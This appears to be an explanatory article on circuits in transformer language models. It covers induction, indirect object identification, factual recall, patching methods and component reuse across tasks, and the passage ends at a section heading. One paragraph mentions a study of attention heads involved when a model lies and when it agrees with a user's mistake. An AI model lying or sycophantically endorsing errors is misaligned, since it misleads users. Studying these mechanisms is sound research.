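# How Circuits in Transformer Language Models Share Components and Interfere with One Another

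## Circuits, attention heads and four ways they can interact

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and scores every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary for how well it would continue that text. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, works this way, and so do the far larger models behind current chatbots.

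Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside such a model, and nobody decides in advance what each part will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out afterwards. They often find that a small set of parts, which they call a circuit, is responsible for most of one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are pieces of the computation and whose edges are the interactions between them, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

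Circuits defined this way can interact because all circuits in a model run through the same layers. Two circuits can use the same part, supply each other's inputs, or promote different answers to the same prompt. How they interact depends on what the parts are and how they exchange information.

### The residual stream and the parts that write to it

At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token and, in GPT-2, its position. Each layer then makes two additions: its attention heads add their outputs, and its MLP block adds another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. At the end of the run it is simply a sum:

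final vector = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

The model multiplies this final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the logit of any token splits into the same list of terms. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 terms for heads, 12 for MLP blocks and one for the embedding. (A normalisation step rescales the total first. Analysts usually treat the scale as a constant.)

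An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give formulas that come to this, where x(j) is the stream at position j, and j runs over the current position i and everything before it:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · x(j) · OV

A(i, j) = softmaxⱼ [ x(i) · QK · x(j)ᵀ / √d ]

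The second line is the query-key part. The current position supplies a query, each available position supplies a key, and the better the match, the larger the attention weight A(i, j). The weights add up to one, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The first line is the output-value part, which determines what the head takes from a position and what it writes, regardless of why it attends there. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of this split, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Two useful patterns can therefore interfere inside a single head.

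An MLP block works on each position separately. Its first matrix compares the stream with thousands of patterns, one for each neuron, and a non-linear function turns the matches into activations. Each active neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to looking up values in a memory by their keys.

Heads in different layers can combine because a later head reads what an earlier one wrote. The earlier output changes where the later head attends if it enters through the queries or keys, and what the later head moves if it enters through the values. Heads need not interact at all, because each reads and writes only a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, of a much larger residual stream. But many components share the stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier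 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads delete what earlier components wrote.

The sum is exact, but it describes only a run that has already happened. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, considers the effect of adding a vector to the stream halfway through. Every later layer then receives a different input and responds non-linearly, so the other terms of the sum change as well. The sum therefore does not predict what the model would do with one term missing, which causes much of the difficulty in studying interactions.

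### The induction circuit

The best-known circuit consists of two heads in different layers. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model should continue with "sat".

First, a previous-token head attends one token back at every position and copies information about that token forward, so the stream at "sat" also holds information about "cat". In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head's query matches keys that carry this information. The induction head therefore attends to "sat", the token that followed "cat" last time, and its output-value part raises the logit of "sat". A one-layer model cannot do this because the induction head has to read what a head in an earlier layer has written.

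The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word statistics don't help. The head must show prefix matching (it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one) and copying (its output raises the logit of the token it attends to). They also argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the way predictions improve as a model sees more of a text. Their evidence covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They rate it as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

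### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced a much larger circuit. In their task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 generated sentences, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

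Working backwards from the output, they arrived at 26 heads in seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", copy information about the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
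| Inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative heads | L10H7, L11H10 | At the final "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Replace the name movers after their removal |

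The computation runs in three stages. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads detect that this name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", the inhibition heads read that signal and write it into the queries of the name movers. As a result, the name movers, which could otherwise copy either name, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it.

The IOI circuit therefore already contains the induction circuit, but uses it in an unusual way. An induction head at the second "John" attends to "went". On repeated text, this would promote "went" as the next word, but in the IOI circuit the head's output indicates where "John" appeared earlier. Wang and colleagues separated this position signal from a token signal, which carries the name itself, by feeding the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original run. The logit difference was close to 2.31·P +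 0.99·T, where P is +1 for an intact position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is +1, 0 or −1 for an intact, random or reversed token signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. They left open how an induction head produces a position signal.

They then averaged out every attention head outside the circuit, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. That is a good score, but the circuit did badly on a tougher test. If it is complete, removing some of its heads should hurt the circuit and the full model about equally. A search for counterexamples found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. The description also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed in place throughout. When all the MLP blocks after the first are removed, the model prefers the wrong name.

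A head's number identifies it only within one trained model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit in GPT-2 medium and finds the same kinds of inhibition and mover heads in different places. In that model, the negative head L19H1 attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model. To find heads with these roles in other models, researchers need tests with cut-offs. For instance, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) counts a head as a name mover if its copy score, a measure of how reliably it promotes the name it attends to, exceeds 10%.

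### Recalling a fact

An IOI prompt contains its own answer, but to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" the model has to produce "Seattle" from its weights. Researchers have mapped the stages of this recall pathway, though they have described its individual heads in less detail than those of the IOI circuit.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 facts. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject (such as "Space Needle"), which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the normal run. Restoring middle-layer MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention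 outputs at that token recovered only 1.6, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the order of the steps in factual recall in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

In the first stage, enrichment, MLP blocks across the early layers add many associations to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues took the 50 tokens that best matched that stream and counted how many were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half. Cancelling the early MLP blocks reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

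Next, the relation ("is in downtown") reaches the final position. Information from the subject arrives in later layers, and blocking attention to the subject in those layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

The last stage is extraction, in which later attention heads select the relevant attribute from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of queries, at least one attention layer's update at the final position had the model's answer as its top token. The same was true of MLP blocks in 31.3% of queries. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's stream, so this stage involves real selection. In 30.2% of the GPT-2 XL cases, the weights of at least one attention head linked the subject to the answer, so MLP blocks do not store all the facts.

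The division of labour may depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the account above. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more than MLP blocks at the subject's last token. However, restoring early attention had a large effect while severing it changed little, and the paper relied on a third method that zeroes whole stretches of layers. The Qwen result is worth taking seriously, but it is less settled than the GPT one.

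Most evidence about individual heads comes from GPT-2, Pythia (a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained for this sort of study) and other open models of up to roughly 14 billion parameters. Small models are still the usual test bed. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI in GPT-2 small as its test case. Researchers mostly don't know whether the same heads and roles exist in the largest commercial models.

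### Measuring what a component does

An invented example shows how the standard measurements differ. Suppose only three heads matter on the Mary and John prompt. An inhibition head steers a mover head towards "Mary" but writes nothing to the logits itself. The mover head adds 4 to the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A later negative head reads what the mover head wrote and writes back a quarter of it with the opposite sign, −1, so the logit difference is 3. On a swapped prompt, where Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer, every sign reverses and the difference is −3.

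| Intervention | Mover head | Negative head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −1 | 3 |
| Zero ablation of the mover head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation of the mover head | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Patching the mover head from the swapped prompt | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| Patching the inhibition head from the swapped prompt | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| Patching only the path from mover head to logits | −4 | −1 | −5 |
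| Patching only the path from mover head to negative head | +4 | +1 | 5 |

A component's direct contribution is its own term in the sum. A researcher computes it by taking the dot product of the component's output with each name's unembedding vector and subtracting one result from the other. Here the direct contribution is 4 for the mover head, −1 for the negative head and 0 for the inhibition head. This method needs only one ordinary run of the model, but it makes the inhibition head look useless even though the mover head depends on it.

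Ablation removes a component and lets the rest of the model respond. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. In the example, doing this to the mover head reduces the preference for "Mary" by 3, less than the head's direct contribution of 4, because the negative head no longer has anything to counteract. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average over other sentences, which in the example still favours "Mary" by 0.4. Wang and colleagues prefer mean ablation, arguing that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on the usual average. They average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name appears in a certain position but removes the information about which name it is.

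Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a different prompt. The inhibition head makes no direct contribution to the answer, but patching in its output from the swapped prompt shifts the mover head's attention to "John" and reverses the answer, changing the logit difference from 3 to −3.

Path patching changes what one component sends to one chosen receiver and leaves its other routes unchanged, so it can separate the mover head's two effects. The swap changes the result by −8 along the direct path to the logits and by +2 through the negative head. These sum to −6, the total from ordinary patching. Real models are not linear, so the effects of separate paths seldom sum exactly to the total.

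Patching results also depend on the choice of prompts and on the direction of the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Patching between these two prompts finds components that handle the landmark and misses any that behave the same for both. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The first test finds components A and B if the answer needs both, because corrupting either one breaks it. If either is enough on its own, the answer survives corrupting one of them, and only the second test finds them.

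A further problem concerns circuits in particular. Suppose patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. Circuit diagrams tend to assume that the number would stay the same if an earlier head changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot check this, because it never visits the combinations that matter. Their remedy measures the later head's effect twice, once with the earlier head as it was and once with it changed, and compares:

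[ y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B) ] − [ y(A, B′) − y(A, B) ]

Here y is the logit difference, A and B are the earlier and later heads' outputs, and a prime marks a replaced output. Zero means the later head's effect carries over. In the invented example, the result is exactly zero because the inhibition head acts only through the mover head. For the real link between an inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also met its size criteria. Kadu and colleagues call the finding exploratory because their comparison with control heads was unresolved. The finding supports one link in one small model, and most published links haven't been tested this way.

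### Four relations between circuits

One circuit can feed another, meaning that its output is an input to the other. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token and induction heads work together on any repeated text, and in IOI the inhibition heads take their output as input. When Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the inhibition heads themselves. Path patching suits this kind of interaction because it tests one connection at a time.

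Two circuits can share a component. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on strings of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, a task with no names or grammar. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern. Most of the name mover and backup heads also pushed towards the correct next token, so their function is not specific to names. Sharing a component does not necessarily mean that two circuits conflict. The same head can do the same copying for both tasks or something different in each, as the induction heads do in IOI. Showing that a component is shared requires measuring it on both tasks.

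Two circuits can promote different answers. A conflict prompt is designed to cause this: "The Space Needle is in the city of Paris. The Space Needle is in the city of". The induction circuit finds the earlier "of" and promotes "Paris", while the factual-recall pathway promotes "Seattle". Both write into the same sum, and the model favors the city with the larger total. Their direct contributions to the logit difference between the two cities have opposite signs. Components within a single circuit also oppose each other. The IOI circuit on its own has a logit difference of 3.1 to 3.3 with one of its two negative heads removed, and 4.07 with both removed.

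Finally, one part can compensate for the loss of another. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads that had contributed little before now supplied most of the answer. The name movers are the main writers of the answer in the intact model, but the 5% drop alone would make them look unimportant. Detecting compensation therefore requires measuring the remaining heads again after the removal. Heads that normally work against the answer can also compensate. L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary" relative to "John" in the intact model and raises it once the name movers are gone.

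## Comparing circuits traced separately for two tasks

Researchers can check whether two circuits share components by tracing each one separately in the same model. They use patching to find the components that matter for each task and count those that appear in both circuits. They then look at attention patterns and outputs to see whether a shared component does the same job in both tasks.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared circuits traced separately for IOI and a task called Colored Objects. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, 384 in all.

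### Names and colours in GPT-2 medium

A Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then lists three different objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks for the colour of one of them. Like IOI, the task requires picking one of several items in the prompt and copying it, though it involves no names and no giving or receiving. GPT-2 medium ranked the right name above the wrong one on every IOI prompt. On Colored Objects it always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

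Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by path patching, working backwards from the output. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits and kept the heads with the largest effects. Next they looked for earlier heads that influenced where those heads attended by affecting their queries. Finally they looked for the heads that supplied information to this second group.

The first step revealed mostly the same mover heads on both tasks. For example, L15H14 and L16H15 accounted for 28% and 13% of the logit difference on Colored Objects and were also important in IOI. The last step revealed many of the same duplicate-token and induction heads, which in Colored Objects detect that the object in the question appeared earlier.

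The circuits differ in the middle step, where Colored Objects uses three "content gatherer" heads (L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15) instead of IOI's three inhibition heads (L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13). The content gatherers attend to the question and pass on which object it asks about, which steers the mover heads towards the right colour instead of away from a wrong answer. Blocking their attention to the question cut accuracy to 35%, about chance. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads in those layers left it at 49.9%. The negative head L19H1, which helps on IOI, contributed only about 1% of the logit difference on Colored Objects.

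In total, Merullo and colleagues report that the tasks share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

### What the 78% means

The 32 appears to be the number of distinct heads across the two circuits, since 25 are shared, four are only in the IOI circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative head), and three are only in the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers). On this reading, the IOI circuit has 29 heads, the Colored Objects circuit has 28, and the 78% is a Jaccard index. The shared heads would be 89% of the smaller circuit.

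These counts are approximate. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each patching stage, which is about 8 of 384. Three stages would then give at most 24 heads per task, not 28 or 29. They also say they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

Still, the overlap is far too large to be chance. For two random sets of 29 and 28 heads:

expected shared heads = 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

expected Jaccard index ≈ 2.1 / (29 + 28 − 2.1) ≈ 4%

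This comparison slightly underestimates the overlap expected by chance, because important heads tend to cluster in certain layers. But even if both sets were drawn at random from the same 8 layers, which have 128 heads in total, they would share only about 6 heads on average, for a Jaccard index of 13%.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for heads that are important both when a model lies and when it agrees with a user's mistake. It selects the top √N of a model's N heads for each task, so about one head would be shared by chance. It then compares the actual overlap with that of random sets of heads, including sets matched by layer. A head must also write in a similar direction on both tasks to count as shared.

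Two tasks can easily overlap more than chance would predict, though, because any two prompts with repeated words may use the same induction heads. Comparing the 78% with the overlap between less similar tasks is more useful, so Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 medium.

One circuit was traced for the greater-than task, in which the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. This circuit has nine heads and nine MLP blocks, and the MLP blocks do most of the numerical comparison. Three of the heads, all induction heads, also appear in the IOI circuit. The Colored Objects circuit shares those three heads and one mover head.

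The other task was naming a country's capital. Its circuit has seven heads and nine MLP blocks, and four of the heads are mover heads that also appear in the IOI and Colored Objects circuits.

Merullo and colleagues give these overlaps as 17% to 25%, but they divide by the size of the new circuit and include its MLP blocks, whereas the 78% covers only heads. Counting only heads and using the Jaccard index throughout puts all the comparisons on the same scale:

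| Pair of tasks | Shared heads | Heads in either circuit | Jaccard index | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and Colored Objects | 25 | 32 | 78% | 4% |
| IOI and greater-than | 3 | 35 | 9% | 2% |
| Colored Objects and greater-than | 4 | 33 | 12% | 2% |
| IOI and capitals | 4 | 32 | 13% | 1% |
| Colored Objects and capitals | 4 | 31 | 13% | 1% |

IOI and Colored Objects clearly have much more in common than the other pairs, but differences in circuit size exaggerate the gap. The capitals circuit has only seven heads, so its Jaccard index with IOI's 29-head circuit could not exceed 24% even if the IOI circuit included all seven.

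### Correcting four heads

The inhibition heads aren't part of the Colored Objects circuit, but they are active on that task's prompts. They attend to all three listed colours and to the answer in the solved example, so they reduce the mover heads' attention to the right colour as well as the wrong ones. Replacing their outputs with outputs from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

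If inhibition heads control mover heads in general, and not only when the prompt contains names, then making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours should help the model choose the right one. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to split their attention between the two wrong colours.

| Heads corrected | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
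|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model made no new mistakes. However, the experimenters had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the 93.7% is not a practical improvement. The gain from the negative head is unsurprising, because the head was now lowering the scores of the wrong colours.

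After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among all the heads that the experimenters had not altered, those that affected the output more beforehand tended to gain more (rank correlation 0.69). L12H3 also writes a little to the logits directly, but not enough to explain the improvement.

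The intervention is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap in heads, because two circuits could contain the same heads but connect them differently. The intervention tests a connection, and the heads expected from the account of IOI responded in the expected direction on a different task.

This does not show that GPT-2 medium normally solves Colored Objects this way. Without intervention, the inhibition heads slightly interfere with the task. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about the object arrives too late for these heads to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so there is little opportunity for information to pass from one group to the other.

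### Naming capitals in GPT-2 small

Researchers can also compare a new circuit with a published one from the same model. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied GPT-2 small, so its circuit can be compared with the original IOI circuit. The study combined 15 countries with 15 wordings of "the capital of X is" and used path patching to find the heads that affected the answer.

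The heads L9H8 and L10H0 contributed most to the answer. Both attend to the country and copy its name to the final position. L10H0 is also one of the three name mover heads in IOI. The two heads that reduced support for the answer, L10H7 and L11H10, are the two negative heads in IOI.

L9H8 is more specialised. Its output-value weights can map some countries directly to their capitals, and it was inactive when Lv and colleagues asked the model which company developed a product such as the iPhone. L10H0 stayed active on that task. The capitals circuit therefore seems to combine a general copying head with one specific to countries.

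The heads mostly deliver the country's name, and the capital overtakes it only after the MLP block in layer 10. That block adds a vector that shifts the residual stream from the country towards the capital. Merullo and colleagues describe a different order in GPT-2 medium, where enrichment comes first and the mover heads then extract the capital. Both studies call these heads mover heads, but they carry "France" in the first account and "Paris" in the second. The models and methods differ, so it is unclear how far the two accounts conflict.

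Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer makes the model less confident in the right answer. Most of its heads attend to the first token and promote common words such as "and". The final MLP block then pushes the prediction towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often each occurs in ordinary text, though they could test this only in GPT-2 models. When they counteracted both effects in GPT-2 small, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They suggest that lowering confidence protects the model from large losses when its answer is wrong.

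The damping itself appeared across the models and tasks tested. Components that dampen every answer could therefore appear in the circuits for two tasks that otherwise have nothing in common.

### Continuing numbers and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three much more similar tasks, in which GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months. The items were spread through short sentences, for instance about people born in February, March and April. They removed components one at a time and left a component out if the circuit still kept at least 80% of the model's logit difference without it.

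Four heads were important on all three tasks, meaning that removing any one of them from a circuit reduced performance by more than 20%:

- L0H1 is a duplicate-token head that IOI also uses. It probably responds to the repeated words in the prompts, not to the sequences.
- L4H4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it linked only the months.
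- L7H11 carries information about the sequence to the final position.
- L9H1 attends to the latest item and promotes the next one. It had the next number among its top five outputs for 87% of numerals from 1 to 97, while the average head managed 3%.

The MLP block in layer 9 matters even more. Removing it cut performance by over 90%, and the right answer usually appeared only after this block.

Even here, a shared head's output differs somewhat between tasks. Given a month, L9H1 sometimes promotes the next rank, such as "third" after "February", but it does not promote the next month. Another part of the model presumably turns that rank into "March".

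Lan and colleagues also tested the model on each task after ablating everything outside another task's circuit. The scores below are percentages of the full model's logit difference.

| Circuit left intact | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuits are not interchangeable. The numerals circuit does better on months than the full model, but the months circuit keeps less than half of the performance on numerals. The Jaccard index is symmetric, so it does not capture this difference. All but one of the heads in the numerals circuit also belong to the number-words circuit, yet the numerals circuit scores only 48% on number words, so the few extra components in the number-words circuit must matter a great deal.

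The IOI circuit fails on all three tasks, even though this version includes L0H1 and every MLP block. Sharing some important components with another task's circuit is therefore not enough for a circuit to perform that task.

Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a model with 1,024 heads. When they removed all the heads in a sequence circuit (roughly 80 to 90), the model failed on 98% to 100% of the two-digit addition problems they tested, compared with 33% when they removed 100 random heads. This suggests that arithmetic and sequence continuation use some of the same heads, but removing so many at once makes it hard to tell which ones matter or why.

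### Instructions and examples

The same method can compare two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. A prompt might state the task ("The capital city of Japan is") or illustrate it with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that respond to the task itself in both cases.

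They converted each head's output into the tokens it most promotes. Some heads promoted words that describe the task, such as "cities" when the answer was a capital or "opposite" when it was an antonym. They call these lexical task heads. A head qualified if, on at least 10% of prompts of a given style, at least one of its top ten tokens was on a list of words for the task.

Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to both prompt styles. This figure isn't directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' 78%, because it covers only one kind of head and may use a different denominator. The criterion for counting a head as a lexical task head is also quite loose.

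A patching experiment strengthens the case. Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of these heads over many prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which does not specify a task. The model then gave more correct answers, and the effect was similar whether the outputs came from prompts with instructions or prompts with examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, worked much less well, even though related tasks use some of the same heads.

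One head can represent different tasks. For example, L16H25 promotes words like "cities" when the model has to name a capital and words like "companies" when it has to name a manufacturer. Finding L16H25 in both circuits would show that the tasks share a head, but not that the head sends the same information in both.

The two prompt styles also differ in some ways. Earlier researchers identified another group of heads whose outputs, called function vectors, trigger a task after the model has seen examples. Instructions trigger the task through a mostly different set of heads. Yang and colleagues found little overlap between function vector heads and lexical task heads. Instructions and examples therefore seem to work differently when compared by their function vectors, but alike when compared by their lexical task heads. Both comparisons seem to be partly right, because the lexical task heads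 account for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

### How much a circuit overlaps with itself

The overlap between two tasks' circuits is hard to interpret without knowing how much a circuit changes when the task stays the same. If a small change of wording replaces half the circuit, a 50% overlap with another task's circuit may be as high as anyone could expect.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap for connections between components. It traces separate circuits for variants of one task, which differ in features such as syntax or complexity, and compares the most important 5% of connections in each. The average Jaccard index was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variation. Two random sets of this size would score about 0.03, so the circuits overlap much more than they would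 by chance, though they are far from identical. For some pairs of variants, each circuit performed noticeably worse on the other variant's prompts than the circuit traced from those prompts did.

Another approach is to split the prompts for one task in half and trace a circuit from each half. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for tasks in which a model rates text. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of these tasks shared about half or more of their components, and the circuits from two halves of a single task overlapped at least as much. The same components kept appearing, but their most important connections varied between halves. Heads and MLP blocks therefore seem to be a more stable basis for comparison than individual connections.

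Even in comparisons of heads, the less important ones can change. When Lv and colleagues reworded "the capital of X" as "X's capital", L9H8 and L10H0 remained important in GPT-2 small, but L7H8 and L11H2 became more influential. L11H2 is a backup head in IOI, so the rewording could change the measured overlap between the capitals task and IOI. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits that performed one task about equally well, and the most important heads appeared in most of them.

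A helpful baseline for the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects would be the overlap between two IOI circuits traced from differently worded prompts. The seven heads that differ would be stronger evidence of a difference between the tasks if that baseline were 100% than if it were 80%, because at 80% two circuits for the same task would differ almost as much.

### What overlap leaves open

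A model may solve two tasks the same way even when their circuits share few heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI with the ten for Colored Objects. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on Colored Objects, doing the same kind of copying but ranking lower in importance. A bigger model has more heads that can do a given job, so it may use different heads to apply the same method to each task.

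A high overlap can also be misleading, especially when the circuits are made of large units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks, both at the level of whole components and at the level of individual neurons. In Gemma-2 models, using one gradient-based tracing method, the Jaccard index between any two component-level circuits was between 0.62 and 1.00. For neuron-level circuits, the index never exceeded 0.19 in any model tested, except between two closely related sets of multiple-choice science questions. Two tasks can evidently use the same MLP block while relying on different neurons inside it.

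The score of 1.00 came from IOI and a Boolean logic task, whose component-level circuits were identical. Those components may be important for both tasks, but they cannot explain what the model does differently on each. Almost any task might even need them, and finding out requires removing one task's circuit and measuring how much performance drops on other tasks.

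## Removing one task's circuit and measuring another task

To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, researchers can trace one circuit per task, intervene on each circuit in turn, and measure the model's performance on every task. If a circuit is specific, intervening on it should affect its own task much more than the others.

Researchers can remove task B's circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the model then fails at task A, A depends on something in B's circuit. They can also ablate everything except B's circuit, as Lan and colleagues did with their sequence circuits. If the model can still perform A, B's circuit is sufficient for that task.

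Removing task B's circuit and keeping only that circuit can give different impressions of how closely B is related to task A. Suppose A uses parts 1, 2 and 3, and B uses parts 1, 4 and 5. Removing B's circuit breaks A because part 1 is gone, so the tasks look closely related. If only B's circuit is kept, A also breaks, but because parts 2 and 3 are gone, and the tasks look separate.

### Estimating the effects of patching

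A crossed study needs many circuits, and patching one connection at a time is slow. GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 connections between components. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once, from two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive the output is to each internal value):

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is a component's output on the original prompt and a′ is its output on an altered prompt. The gradient g is the rate at which the model's score for the right answer changes with the component's output.

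The estimate assumes that this rate is constant from a to a′. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If a is 3 and a′ is 0, patching lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. If the blends give activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is −1.2, much closer to the true change of −1.

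This method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of real patching. But on IOI, its circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same product but computes g differently. Its backward pass treats attention patterns as constants and replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani give these rules in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, where they use both EAP-IG and RelP. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced the method in *RelP* (2025) and found that on IOI it approximated real patching better than plain attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs.

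A method that holds attention patterns constant assigns no importance to a head that affects the answer only by changing where later heads attend. The inhibition heads in IOI work largely this way. EAP-IG counts such effects, so the two methods can rank the same components quite differently.

### Six tasks in five models

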